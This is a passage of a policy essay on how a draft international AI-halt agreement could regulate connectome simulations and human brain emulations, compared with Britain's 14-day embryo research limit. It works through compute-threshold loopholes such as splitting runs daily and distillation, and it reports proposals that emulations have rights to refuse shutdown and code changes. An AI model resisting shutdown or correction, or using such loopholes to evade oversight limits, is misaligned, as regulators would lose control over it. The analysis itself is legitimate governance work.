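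Lyra Bubbles's fly played *Beat Saber*, in which players slice blocks in time to music, far better. She trained it by reinforcement learning on replays of a song. But *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports her explanation that the fly is overtrained on one track, cannot play others and makes little use of what it sees. Mineault, a neuroscientist, looked for the source code behind the demonstrations and judged that most of those he found lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.

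Jessica Paquette's *Super Mario 64* player mostly jumped and ran into walls. According to her note on the published code, GPT Astra wrote all of it. Neither her post nor Smith's mentions any learning. *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn't Learn* (Downes, 2026) summarises another experiment, in which the programmer tried several ways of teaching the network *Pong* and none worked.

The published accounts of these games include no comparison with scrambled wiring, so there is no evidence that the fly's connections helped. The *Beat Saber* fly could be another digital sphinx, in which training produced the behavior and a random network would have worked as well as the connectome.

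In the same fortnight, Peter Wang and Nico Christie, an AI researcher, posted on X that they had found a group of neurons that could let the fly navigate by rapidly changing the strengths of its synapses. Wang called this a kind of continual learning that today's language models lack. The post is weak evidence, and they may be wrong about the fly. But their claim deserves more attention than the games because it is an example of someone searching a connectome for a learning method that AI does not have, which is what critics of emulation research expect people to do.

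### Is the fly's wiring better than random?

Scientists have compared real wiring with scrambled wiring, which the game programmers did not do, and the results are mixed. Minnick and colleagues found that real wiring had a large advantage in following smells, a natural task for a fly. For walking, *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (2026) reports that scrambled networks can also produce a leg rhythm, but that the real wiring is best at coordinating opposing muscles. This suggests that a fly's wiring helps most with details that natural selection would have favored.

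The evidence is more mixed for tasks that flies never perform. Cho and colleagues found that the fly's wiring did better than scrambled wiring at addition and simple English. Popular AI mentions another study that found no consistent advantage in hashing, a way of sorting data for fast searches. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) reports that scrambled networks evolved better behaviour than a compressed version of the fly's connectome. This is probably because scrambling creates shortcuts from sensory neurons to motor neurons, and the task rewarded quick reactions.

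Shortcuts also appeared when Cho and colleagues scrambled their network. The shortest routes from sensory neurons to the output averaged 1.4 steps, compared with 2.6 in the real fly. The shortcuts evidently did not help in their language test, perhaps because the network had to retain a sequence of touches before describing it. About 30% of connections in the real wiring were between neurons that connect in both directions, compared with 0.5% in the scrambled network. Two-way connections might help a network hold information, though nobody has yet shown which feature matters. An AI developer could get the same benefit by adding two-way connections to an ordinary network.

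### What a halt would do to each model

The simulations differ most in what their makers added to the wiring:

| Model | Taken from the animal | Assumed or written by hand | Trained | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | Wiring and cell shapes | Properties of many cells | Connection strengths, to match recordings | No |
| Shiu's fly brain | Wiring and synapse counts | One neuron equation for all cells | Nothing | No |
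| Eon's fly | The same as Shiu's | Link from brain to body | Nothing in the brain | No |
| Minnick and colleagues' fly | Wiring of brain and nerve cord | Neuron equation and two rules for the body | Nothing | In one experiment |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Cell types and links between regions | Individual synapses | Nothing for the model as a whole | No |
| Digital sphinx | A worm's wiring | Random links from the fly's senses | Decoder | No |
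| *Beat Saber* fly | A fly's wiring | Links to the game | To play one song | No learning beyond its training |

None of the simulated worms, flies or mice has abilities that would worry a government. The simulated fly is bad at most simple video games, which ordinary AI has played well for years. The reason to regulate these models now would be to have a workable rule before more capable ones arrive. The Allen Institute reports estimates that full emulations of a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly are three to eight years away.

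Plasticity is a less useful dividing line for small animals than it might seem. Minnick and colleagues gave their simulated fly a learning rule that biologists have observed in real flies. The rule weakened the output synapses of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells, when a dopamine signal arrived. After training, the fly turned away from an odour it had previously approached, but this is only what flies normally learn.

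Under the draft agreement, officials might count this learning as training. It would make no practical difference. The network has 11.75 million connections, and even if the computer updated each one 10,000 times a second at 2 FLOP per update, the total would be:

11.75 × 10^6 × 10^4 × 2 ≈ 2.4 × 10^11 FLOP per simulated second

At that rate, the simulated fly could learn continuously for over 1,300 years before it reached the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP. A detailed mouse cortex would reach it much sooner. Each simulated second takes 32 seconds on Fugaku, which can perform about 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, for a total of at most 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP. If the cortex had plasticity and officials counted its learning as training, it could reach the threshold after about 12 minutes of simulated life. The limits would therefore restrict a simulated mouse learning ordinary mouse behavior long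 before they restricted a simulated fly that someone was training to do office work.

Even the fly's natural learning needed some adjustment by hand. In the unmodified network, any smell activated 68% of the cells that represent odours, compared with 5–10% in a living fly. The simulated fly learned to avoid one specific smell only after the team reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. A ban on all fitted parameters would have forbidden this correction, which made the model more like the animal.

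### Species, size or attachments

The simplest rule would allow simulations of some species and forbid others, or set a maximum number of neurons. Inspectors can count simulated neurons fairly easily, and neuron counts differ widely between animals. A limit of a million neurons would allow simulations of every worm and fly but not the Fugaku simulation.

A limit on neurons could wrongly prohibit the Fugaku model, which has no trained skills, while permitting the *Beat Saber* fly, which does. It would also allow someone to attach a very large trained network to a simulated worm, because the worm itself would still have only 302 neurons. The digital sphinx is a small-scale example of this. A rule based on species also has trouble with hybrids and with models that keep an animal's general plan but multiply its size.

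A rule based on what developers attach to the model would deal with the sphinx. Developers would have to list every component between the simulated brain and the outside world, and say which ones were trained and for what purpose. Components that follow fixed rules, like those of Minnick and colleagues, would be exempt. A trained decoder would be acceptable if it were small and learned only the emulated animal's movements, but not if it learned to write code.

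This rule needs some tolerance for trained parts, because biologists have not yet measured how a fly's motor neurons produce forces in its legs. Brunton and colleagues still hope that simulated animals will become useful once the connections between brain and body are better grounded in biology. Until then, some teams will train the parts they cannot base on measurements, and their models may walk well without working the way a real fly does. That is bad for science, but there is no reason to forbid it under a halt on AI.

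The rule has to cover every trained part of the system, not only the attachments, because the brain network can be trained too. Cho and colleagues fixed the inputs and outputs in advance and trained only the connections of the fly network. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise used the fly's wiring as the structure of a controller for a simulated body. The rule should apply the same test to each trained part as to the visual model, which is whether the living animal performs the task. The walking controller would pass because living flies walk.

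An inspector could also scramble the wiring and run the model again. If it performed just as well, the claim to be emulating an animal would be hard to believe. But a drop in performance would not prove that the work was harmless, since the addition network also got worse when its makers scrambled it, and an AI company would be looking for wiring that helps with human tasks. The result would also depend on how the inspector scrambled the wiring, because of the shortcuts.

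For worms and flies, a rule about training makes more sense than one about size. Size matters more for an emulated human brain, which could be capable with nothing attached to it and no training beyond what the original person had already learned. A government could reasonably use both rules, with a neuron limit somewhere above the number in a mouse brain as a second safeguard. A lower limit would mainly stop researchers from running large models that cannot do anything yet.

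Enforcement would be hardest for the smallest models. The fly's wiring is already on computers around the world, and AI systems can write the code to connect it to a game. No inspectorate could examine every hobbyist's project, and at present there is little reason to try. It would be more realistic to require disclosure from anyone who publishes a model or seeks an exemption. The hobby project *A real fly brain · in your browser · no install* already does this voluntarily. It states that activity spreads through the neurons according to the real connectome and that its makers wrote the leg rhythm by hand.

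## A human emulation that is taught, edited or optimized

Programmers have to train a simulated fly before it can do anything that flies don't do. A good human emulation would start with everything the person it copied already knew, and it could learn more from everyday experience. No such emulation exists, so a government writing rules for one would have to decide, without any cases to go by, which changes to an emulated mind are part of ordinary life and which are AI development.

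### From running to distilling

In order from the least to the most like AI development, a laboratory could do the following:

| What the laboratory does | What changes | Is it a training run under the draft agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the emulation frozen | Nothing lasting | No |
| Runs it with plasticity | Synapses, through experience | Arguable |
| Teaches it through its senses | Synapses, towards a teacher's goal | Probably |
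| Speeds it up | Nothing in the mind itself | Not unless it is also learning |
| Changes its parameters directly | Whatever the editor chooses | Yes if an algorithm searches for the changes, otherwise doubtful |
| Makes many copies and keeps the best | The version that survives | Yes |
| Distils it into a smaller model | A new network learns to imitate it | Yes, for the new network |

Talking to a frozen emulation is clearly not training, because a conversation it cannot remember does not change its parameters. Scher and colleagues likewise leave prompting out of their list of methods for creating advanced models because it does not change a model's parameters.

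An emulation with plasticity changes, and the agreement leaves unclear whether that counts as training. Teaching is easier to classify as training because the teacher has a goal. The definition also includes "curriculum training", which means giving a network easy examples before hard ones, as schools do with students. An official could therefore classify a mathematics course as a training run but allow the emulation to read novels, even though it might learn as much from the novels.

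Speeding up an emulation does not alter its mind, and the agreement counts operations, not hours. But a living brain cannot be sped up like this. At five times normal speed, which the 2026 LessWrong memo describes as plausible with present hardware, one emulated researcher could do five years' work in a year.

The definition works worst for direct editing. Rewriting a million synapses takes only about a million operations, so no computation limit would restrict it. Finding out which synapses to rewrite takes most of the computation, because somebody has to run the emulation after each attempt. If an algorithm repeatedly makes and tests edits, the whole process is a search that optimizes parameters. A single edit that a scientist chose from theory would probably fall outside the definition.

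Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a process that counts as a search under the agreement. A developer teaches thousands or millions of copies by different methods, tests them, builds the next generation from the best and deletes the rest. The developer could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive.

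A simpler use of copying is to save the emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete that copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. It would probably not count as optimization, because no copy passes on what it learned.

Distillation means training a smaller network to reproduce the emulation's behaviour or the activity of its neurons. Like the language model trained on a diary, a network that learns only from what the emulation says and does is a simulation under the 2025 emulation report's definition, so an exemption for emulation should not cover it.

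### Twenty hours of experience

With the simplest model neurons, an emulation whose learning counted as training would reach the agreement's ban after about 28 hours. The LessWrong memo assumes more realistic neurons, which need 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so the ban would come sooner:

10^24 ÷ (1.4 × 10^19) ≈ 71,000 seconds ≈ 20 hours

Ordinary experience would therefore break the ban within a day.

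The time allowed is probably less than 20 hours. The memo's figure leaves out long-term plasticity, the feature that might make the run count as training. Adding it roughly doubles the computation and cuts the time to about nine hours. The agreement also converts operations to their 16-bit equivalent if that gives a higher total, and the memo's baseline uses 32-bit numbers. If officials counted each 32-bit operation as two 16-bit operations, the time would fall to less than five hours.

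Better programming has a much larger effect in the other direction. The 1.4 × 10^19 figure is for a program that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, although neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second. The memo estimates that a program that uses 16-bit numbers and updates a synapse only when a signal arrives could run the emulation with plasticity at 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP per second, and would reach the ban's limit after 12 to 39 days. The same person could have the same experiences under either program, so how soon the emulation reaches the limit depends more on the software's efficiency than on how much the person has learned.

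Officials could instead count only the operations that change synapses. The memo estimates that one common form of plasticity takes about 10^16 FLOP per second, so an emulation could run for about three years before reaching the limit. But AI developers' totals include the computation used to run the network on each example, so this would be a special rule for brain emulations. A laboratory might prefer to switch the emulation off every night and call each day a new run. Sixteen waking hours would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the prohibited level, but American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each day in advance.

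Approval would also create problems. Officials can suspend an approved run if they see worrying abilities, and the laboratory must give them copies of the model on request, including the final version. If the model is an emulation, these would be copies of a person, or at least complete records of one.

Selection uses up the allowance fastest. Even if each copy runs at only 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, a thousand copies perform more than 10^24 operations in an hour.

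Distillation, oddly, has the most room. The memo cites Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. Suppose that a smaller network ran at that rate and that training it took three times as much computation as running it. The amount of the emulation's activity it could learn from before anyone had to report it would be:

10^22 ÷ (3 × 10^15) ≈ 3.3 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 39 days

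A model trained to imitate an emulated person could learn from more than ten years of that person's activity before it reached the ban. A frozen emulation could supply this material in many short episodes, with no training run of its own. The memo's guess is that distillation could capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour, with much less confidence about months or years. The computation limits alone could therefore forbid running an emulated person for an ordinary day but allow somebody to train a low-computation imitation of that person, though Article VIII's restrictions on research might still stop such a project.

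### The case for strict limits

One of the main hopes for emulation is that it would begin with human values, which nobody knows how to give reliably to AI built from scratch. Editing and selection put that advantage at risk. Shulman expects that cheap emulations would compete for work until their wages barely covered the cost of the computers they ran on. A slightly more productive version could then displace all the others, so developers would face pressure to accept changes that raised output but risked insanity or altered values. Shulman cites Nick Bostrom's warning that such competition could eventually remove happiness, humour and even conscious experience from the future. The likely winners are what Shulman calls superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

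Bostrom and Shulman (2023) also warn, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a country must either regulate their creation or give up the rule of one person, one vote.

Much of this argument depends on emulations being cheap and the market being uncontrolled, and an effective halt would provide some control. Shulman also suggests that people choose, test and cultivate early emulations for benevolence. That would involve the same copying and testing as selecting for productivity, so developers could easily use an exemption for this work to find more productive emulations.

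Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine how a halt to AI development could lead a company to heavily modify an emulation. After AI disasters in the 2030s, governments ban systems more advanced than the leading model of 2030. By 2080 a company has turned to emulation, which is legal because its models do not exceed the ban's benchmarks. The company averages the brain scans of thousands of volunteers into one emulation, Emma, who at first barely functions. Engineers adjust her parameters by trial and error until she thinks coherently. They then erase her memory and alter her whenever she makes a choice they dislike. One stage of this work takes about ten million subjective years.

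The story of Emma, which Bradley and Saad do not offer as a forecast, shows a weakness in any halt that relies on test scores. Emma reaches the benchmarks that trigger safety checks only after the company has made her think coherently, which takes the equivalent of several million years of brain activity. A limit on computation would work better if officials counted the adjustments as training. At 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, ten million years of experience takes about 4 × 10^33 FLOP, over four billion times the draft agreement's limit.

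### What an emulation could claim for itself

The same story also supports an objection to strict limits. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company wrongs Emma. A halt on modification would prevent some of them, such as brainwashing and the deletion of failed versions. But it might require three others: confinement, surveillance and "stunting", which means holding back her abilities for reasons that do not benefit her. Under the draft agreement, a laboratory could avoid the limits most easily by leaving out plasticity. If emulations are conscious, the agreement would encourage laboratories to create people who cannot form memories.

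Philosophers disagree about whether a human emulation would be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently accurate one would be, and that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status whether they run on cells or chips. They reject the views of the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, among others. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 emulation roadmap, recommends caution. In a talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he suggested assuming that an emulation could have the same mental processes as whatever it copies. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals, under which virtual mice, for instance, might get virtual painkillers.

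According to *Can software suffer?* (2014), a publisher's summary of that paper, Sandberg also asks when it is acceptable to "kill" or "revive" an emulation, and what it means to end one copy while others keep running. A 20-hour limit would force officials to answer these questions on the first day. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the states of early AIs so that people can later compensate them for safety restrictions. A laboratory could likewise store an emulation that had reached its limit instead of deleting it.

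The Gizmodo article proposes rights for human emulations, including rights to copy themselves and to refuse shutdown, experiments and changes to their code. It also mentions Sandberg's idea of a right to run in real time, so that an emulation could keep up with the people around it. *Random Rights Are Bad*, an Overcoming Bias blog post, objects that such guarantees can remove options. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so a right to run in real time could rule out a slower, cheaper life that the emulation would have chosen.

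These claims are not equally strong objections to a halt. An emulated person has a strong interest in remembering yesterday and in getting treatment for a malfunction. A right to make unlimited copies is much harder to defend, and Bostrom and Shulman accept that digital minds may need different rules on reproduction because they are so easy to copy.

### Where the line could go

The strictest rule for running emulations would allow only frozen ones, whose parameters stay fixed. Inspectors could check compliance by comparing the parameters before and after a run, but researchers could not use the emulation to study lasting memory. The rule would also require freezing emulations, which is itself morally troubling.

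A more humane-sounding rule would allow any change that a living brain could undergo. It would permit teaching and forbid a laboratory to multiply the size of the cortex. Because living brains also undergo drugs, surgery and indoctrination, it would permit many of Shulman's experiments too. It would also permit some of what happened to Emma, whose makers induced fear and anxiety until she stopped having unwanted thoughts. A narrower rule could allow only what an emulation learns through its senses at normal speed, and ban coercion. That rule would need a separate limit on copies, because a laboratory could otherwise teach a thousand copies in this way and keep the best one.

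The first human emulations will probably be faulty, and a rule that allowed only therapeutic changes would let researchers repair them. The LessWrong memo warns that slightly wrong learning rules could affect an emulation as long-term drug use affects a person, and that wrong ones might leave it effectively insane. Forbidding repairs in such cases would be cruel. Inspectors could tell treatment from enhancement by comparing the emulation with recordings and test results from its donor before the scan. Emma is a composite of thousands of people and has no donor, so they could compare her only with the range of healthy people. They would also have to decide whether removing fatigue or ageing counts as treatment, since both are normal but many people would gladly lose them. A rule that allowed only therapy would not let an emulation learn a language, so it would have to be combined with one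 that permits ordinary learning.

Repairing an emulation also involves selecting among versions. Carboncopies, an emulation research group, lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection as one of the field's ethical problems. Even a project aimed only at a faithful copy would make many flawed versions and keep the closest. Shulman's breeding programme works the same way but has a different goal, so the goal is the best basis for separating the two. An exemption could permit automated fitting that brought an emulation closer to its donor, and forbid keeping a version because it worked better. This would apply the rule that suited the fly models to the emulation of one person. It would not answer Bradley and Saad's objection that each discarded version may have been a person, and that a good life for the final version does nothing for the others.

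Consent cannot replace such a rule. Bostrom and Shulman argue that a mind capable of informed consent should not have to work without it, but they warn that developers could engineer the consent. One unusually compliant person could also make enough copies of themselves to form an enormous exploited underclass. A laboratory could ask for consent from a version saved before any editing, which would help with engineered consent but not if the original person was unusually compliant.

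A workable exemption might therefore allow ordinary learning at normal speed, repairs that make the emulation more like its donor, and a small number of copies, but prohibit distillation. It would have to exclude the emulation's own learning from the computation limits, or the emulation would exceed them within days or weeks. The emulation could still study AI, under the same Article VIII restrictions as anyone else. Bradley and Saad, however, think developers should delay creating such minds until they have resolved the ethical problems. A government that agreed could let laboratories map human brains but forbid them to run a whole-brain emulation.

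## British embryo research: licences and the 14-day limit

Regulators licensing human emulations would have to set rules before knowing what the emulations could do, and while people dispute their moral status. Britain faced a similar problem after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in 1978, because doctors could keep living human embryos outside the body. Some people wanted to forbid all research on these embryos, while scientists wanted to use them to study infertility and disease. In 1990 Parliament permitted the research under licence, but no licence can allow an embryo to be kept for more than 14 days.

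### Why 14 days

The 14-day limit comes from a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. Parliament later created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), largely on the committee's advice. HFEA (2024) lists three principles behind the Warnock report: the law must respect people's strong feelings about embryos; any law has to be a compromise, because people will never agree on an embryo's moral status; and an imperfect law is better than none.

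The committee chose 14 days because the primitive streak appears at about that time. The streak is a line of cells, visible under a microscope, along which the embryo begins to organise its body. Once it appears, the embryo can no longer split into twins, so some people regard this as the start of an individual's development.

Biology was only part of the reason for choosing 14 days. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 28. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes Warnock as denying that the committee drew the number "out of a hat", but her defence of it was mainly practical: "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records."

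Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, no licence can authorise keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14, so an inspector can check compliance from a laboratory's dated records without examining the embryo.

Time in frozen storage does not count towards the 14-day limit, but freezing an embryo does not restart the count. The draft agreement to halt AI has no equivalent rule to stop an emulation laboratory from calling each day a new run. Under a rule like the British one, the laboratory would have to add the days together.

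### What a licence requires

The Act, which Parliament amended in 2008, makes it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence, with some exceptions for fertility treatment. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or ten years for anything that no licence can authorise, such as keeping an embryo past the 14-day limit or placing one in an animal. A licensed scientist who breaks the 14-day limit therefore risks a longer sentence than an unlicensed one who stays within it.

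To get a licence, a laboratory must show that its project serves at least one of eight purposes. Most of them are medical, such as treating infertility, understanding miscarriage or developing treatments for serious disease. The last is "increasing knowledge about the development of embryos", which could describe almost any embryo research, so the list probably excludes very little.

The test of necessity is stricter. The HFEA refuses a licence if the laboratory could do the research without human embryos. A regulator of brain emulation could similarly refuse a licence if the laboratory could answer its scientific question with a fly, a smaller piece of tissue or a frozen emulation. This test would be more useful than a list of approved purposes, because an AI company could easily describe its work as increasing knowledge about the brain.

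The HFEA considers each project separately, grants licences for up to three years and publishes summaries of the projects it approves. Emulation researchers often need to refit a model several times before it works, so licensing a whole project would suit them better than approving each large training run, as the draft agreement requires.

Scientists do not control the HFEA. Nine of the 14 members at its November 2024 meeting were lay people, according to the minutes in HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2025). Baroness Deech, a former chair, recalled in a House of Lords debate that her colleagues had included a bishop, a rabbi and an actress. Lay membership suits a dispute about moral status, which embryologists cannot resolve. It would also suit decisions about how to treat an emulated person, but lay members would be less help in judging whether a new fitting method could improve AI.

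The HFEA has limited powers of enforcement. It can add conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it, but the legal grounds for all three are the same. It therefore needs a case for closing a laboratory before it can impose a milder penalty, although it can suspend a licence immediately and on weaker proof. It cannot issue fines, and it asks for that power in its briefing *House of Lords debate* (2026). Its concern is mainly with fertility clinics, where suspension disrupts patients' treatment. An emulation regulator with only severe penalties would face a similar problem if suspending a licence meant switching off an emulated person.

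Inspections can also be inconsistent. In the debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the fertility specialist Lord Winston said that inspectors praised his research laboratory one year and condemned it the next, although it had changed nothing they had praised. He blamed a new set of inspectors, some of whom he thought were jealous competitors, and said that one of Europe's best embryologists gave up embryo research as a result. This is only Winston's side of an old dispute. Still, the risk would be greater in a field as small as brain emulation, where most qualified inspectors would know the laboratories they inspected.

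A standing regulator also needs money. The HFEA gets about 95% of its income from charges for its regulatory work, in a sector that treated over 52,000 IVF patients in 2023. Emulation has no comparable industry to pay for inspections, so governments would have to fund them.

### An embryo made without fertilisation

The 1990 Act originally defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Scientists then learned to make mammalian embryos from adult cells without fertilisation. In cell nuclear replacement, the method that produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, they remove the nucleus from an unfertilised egg, replace it with the nucleus of a body cell, and stimulate the egg to divide.

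The government assumed that the Act covered human embryos made this way. The Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group opposed to embryo research, went to court to argue that it did not. As the article *Cell phoney* explains, a win would have exposed a gap that Parliament might have to fill with a new law, and the campaigners presumably hoped for a ban on cloning.

The campaigners won at first, when Mr Justice Crane ruled in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* in November 2001 that a cloned embryo fell outside the Act because fertilisation had never taken place. Within weeks Parliament passed an emergency law that banned placing a cloned embryo in a woman. That law did not regulate creating one for research, so on the judge's reading anyone could do so without a licence. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in January 2002, and the campaigners appealed to the House of Lords,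 then Britain's highest court. Five judges heard the case in February 2003 and ruled unanimously against the campaigners on 13 March.

Lord Bingham reasoned from Parliament's purpose, which was to regulate the creation and use of live human embryos outside the body. He thought Parliament had mentioned fertilisation only because it knew of no other way to make such an embryo. By analogy, he said, a court cannot apply a law about dogs to cats, but it can apply it to an animal that people now consider a dog, even if they did not when Parliament passed the law. According to the summary in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, Lord Steyn added that courts should normally treat a statute as "always speaking", which means applying it to present conditions.

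The campaigners also argued that if the Act did apply, it banned the technique outright, because it forbade replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo. The judges rejected this too, because scientists were replacing the nucleus of an egg, which was not yet an embryo. The judges read one clause broadly and the other literally, and the result was the licensing system that the government had always assumed was in place.

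The ruling has a serious weakness. *Shoddy judgement from law lords*, published by the Progress Educational Trust, a fertility and genetics charity, points out that some forms of mammalian cloning were already well known in 1990. The Warnock report had already discussed making embryos by nuclear replacement. If Parliament knew about the technique and still wrote "fertilisation", it may have meant to leave cloned embryos out. The judges' reading was better policy, since the alternative left cloned embryos unregulated, but that doesn't show Parliament intended it.

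In 2008 Parliament solved the problem by rewriting the definition of an embryo. The Act now covers a "live human embryo" and any egg undergoing fertilisation or "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". It also lets ministers extend the definition by regulation when the science changes.

An exemption for brain emulation could lead to a similar dispute over interpretation. The campaigners wanted a narrow reading of the Act to show that it did not cover cloning, whereas an AI company would want a broad reading of "emulation" so that the exemption covered its product. A court could consider the exemption's purpose and refuse to apply it to a network that began as a fly's connectome and ended up writing software. But the draft agreement gives laboratories and campaign groups no court to approach, so its drafters would need to state the exemption's purpose in the text.

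### Models that resemble embryos

The new wording still does not deal with stem-cell-based embryo models. Scientists make these without sperm or eggs, by growing human stem cells so that they organise themselves much as an early embryo does. Some models imitate a single tissue or stage of development, while others look much more like a whole embryo and include the tissues that would form the placenta.

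Lawyers and scientists broadly agree that today's models are not embryos under the Act, so researchers need no licence from the HFEA to make them and the 14-day limit does not apply. The HFEA believes that ministers could not bring the models under the Act without further reform, even by using their power to extend the definition of an embryo. Other rules cover part of the work. A laboratory that derives stem cells from human embryos must deposit a sample of each cell line in the UK Stem Cell Bank, which oversees later research with it. The law on human tissue stops applying to stem cells made from skin or blood once the cell line exists.

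In July 2024 Cambridge Reproduction, a university research centre, and PET published a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, researchers must not place an embryo model in the womb of a person or an animal, and should grow models for the shortest time they need. An oversight committee would set a time limit for each project, with no overall maximum, and keep a register of studies. Critics told the HFEA that this would let scientists approve one another's work, and some wanted a fixed maximum to keep public trust. The HFEA's scientific advisers also favoured upper limits eventually, but thought a single limit would be hard to set now because the models vary so much and do not pass through an embryo's stages in order.

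The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many countries follow, has also had trouble classifying embryo models. In 2021 it asked for full review of "integrated" models, which represent the whole embryo, but only notification of "non-integrated" ones. Scientists found some models hard to place in either group, and in 2025 the society dropped the distinction. It now asks for appropriate oversight of every three-dimensional model, a scientific reason for making it and a planned end point. It forbids growing any model to the point where it might survive as a baby.

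Countries differ on whether to treat embryo models as embryos. A French advisory body concluded in 2023 that the models are not embryos, because they come from stem cells and nobody intends them for reproduction. *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) discusses the next update of the country's bioethics law, in which France may reconsider its rules. The Health Council of the Netherlands considered what the models might become, and proposed treating the most complete ones as "non-conventional embryos" with a 28-day limit. The Dutch government has not acted on this proposal.

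In Australia, the statutory definition of an embryo includes some models. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, says this has effectively halted research on them there. The Council wants Britain to amend the Act to state that models and embryos are legally distinct, ban the use of models for reproduction, and create a regulatory sandbox, in which officials could try out rules on a small scale. British law had not changed by June 2026. Scientists are still discussing what the rules should be based on. In *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*, Starr (2026) reports on an ethical framework from Naomi Moris and colleagues.

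A broad definition of AI can do harm even if officials can grant exceptions later. Australia has a licensing system for embryo research, and the work still stopped. A narrow definition leaves gaps, as in Britain, where a laboratory can study something increasingly similar to an embryo while staying entirely outside the Act. A halt would have both problems if it exempted models copied from brains but had no rule for networks that behave like brains and have a different origin.

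The 14-day limit makes the models harder to classify. To find out whether a model develops like an embryo after two weeks, scientists would have to compare it with a real embryo of the same age, which the law forbids them to grow. A ban on running emulations with plasticity would similarly prevent researchers from learning whether a copied brain forms memories as the original did.

### The proposal for 28 days

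When Warnock's committee reported, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than about seven days. By 2016, teams in Britain and the United States had grown human embryos for 13 days, then destroyed them to comply with the 14-day limit. Researchers have since grown monkey embryos for 20 days or more, so human embryos could probably survive past 14 days.

The HFEA's members considered the limit in November 2024. PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced the recommendation at the charity's conference. The HFEA's paper for the meeting explains that many miscarriages happen and many birth defects begin between days 14 and 28, a period that scientists can hardly study at present. After 28 days, they can use some tissue from miscarriages and abortions. The closing of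 the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, would also provide a visible marker for the new limit, because it happens at about 28 days.

Opponents argue that scientists have not finished studying the second week, and that extending the limit would lead to demands for further extensions. Some respondents to an HFEA consultation worried that the embryo might begin to feel something. The HFEA replies that a 28-day embryo has only the precursors of a brain and nervous system. The campaign group Right To Life UK accuses the HFEA of ignoring overwhelming opposition to other proposals for loosening the rules on embryo research. Surveys suggest that the public is less hostile. In a 2022 poll, 41% of people supported embryo research and 18% opposed it, and most of the 70 participants in a later public discussion favoured some extension if strict regulation continued. Neither result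 shows that most people in Britain want a 28-day limit.

The limit is still 14 days. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that there was no time to reform the Act in the current parliamentary session. Baroness Deech suggested a narrower measure that would let ministers extend the limit through regulations. The HFEA's briefing for that debate focused on patients, online clinics and fines, and did not mention the 28-day proposal. The Nuffield Council planned to publish a review of the rule in autumn 2026, and its *Public dialogue* page, updated on 3 December, still treats the rule's future as an open question.

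### Did the limit ever hold anything back?

BioEdge's *UK scientists to push for 28-day limit on cultivation of embryos* calls 14 days an arbitrary number that nobody questioned because embryos were so hard to keep alive. The history partly supports this. For the limit's first quarter of a century, no scientist could keep an embryo alive past 14 days. The regulator recommended doubling the limit only eight years after scientists first came close to reaching it.

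But the limit has also held since 2016, when it began to constrain scientists in practice. The Nuffield Council notes that laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because of the law, not technical difficulty. More than a dozen countries, including China, India and Japan, have adopted the same rule without a treaty requiring them to. It may have helped that the limit was easy to obey for years, which gave the HFEA time to build a reputation before it had to refuse anything that scientists badly wanted.

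Limits on brain emulation would start in the same position. A laboratory that models flies could accept the draft agreement's reporting threshold today without changing its work, because its training runs are far too small. Its compliance would reveal little about how it would behave when it was close to running a mouse or human brain. A government should expect pressure to raise the limit at that point, and could decide in advance who may change it and on what evidence. The British system deliberately makes the limit hard to change. The HFEA can recommend a new one, but only Parliament can enact it. The draft agreement leaves exceptions to its technical staff, subject to a veto.

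### What could replace the primitive streak

Emulation has no event like the appearance of the primitive streak. Normal embryos go through the same stages in the same order and at about the same speed, so an embryo's age in days is a good guide to its development. A laboratory could start an emulation of an adult brain with all its knowledge already in place, so the fourteenth day would not mark any particular stage in its development.

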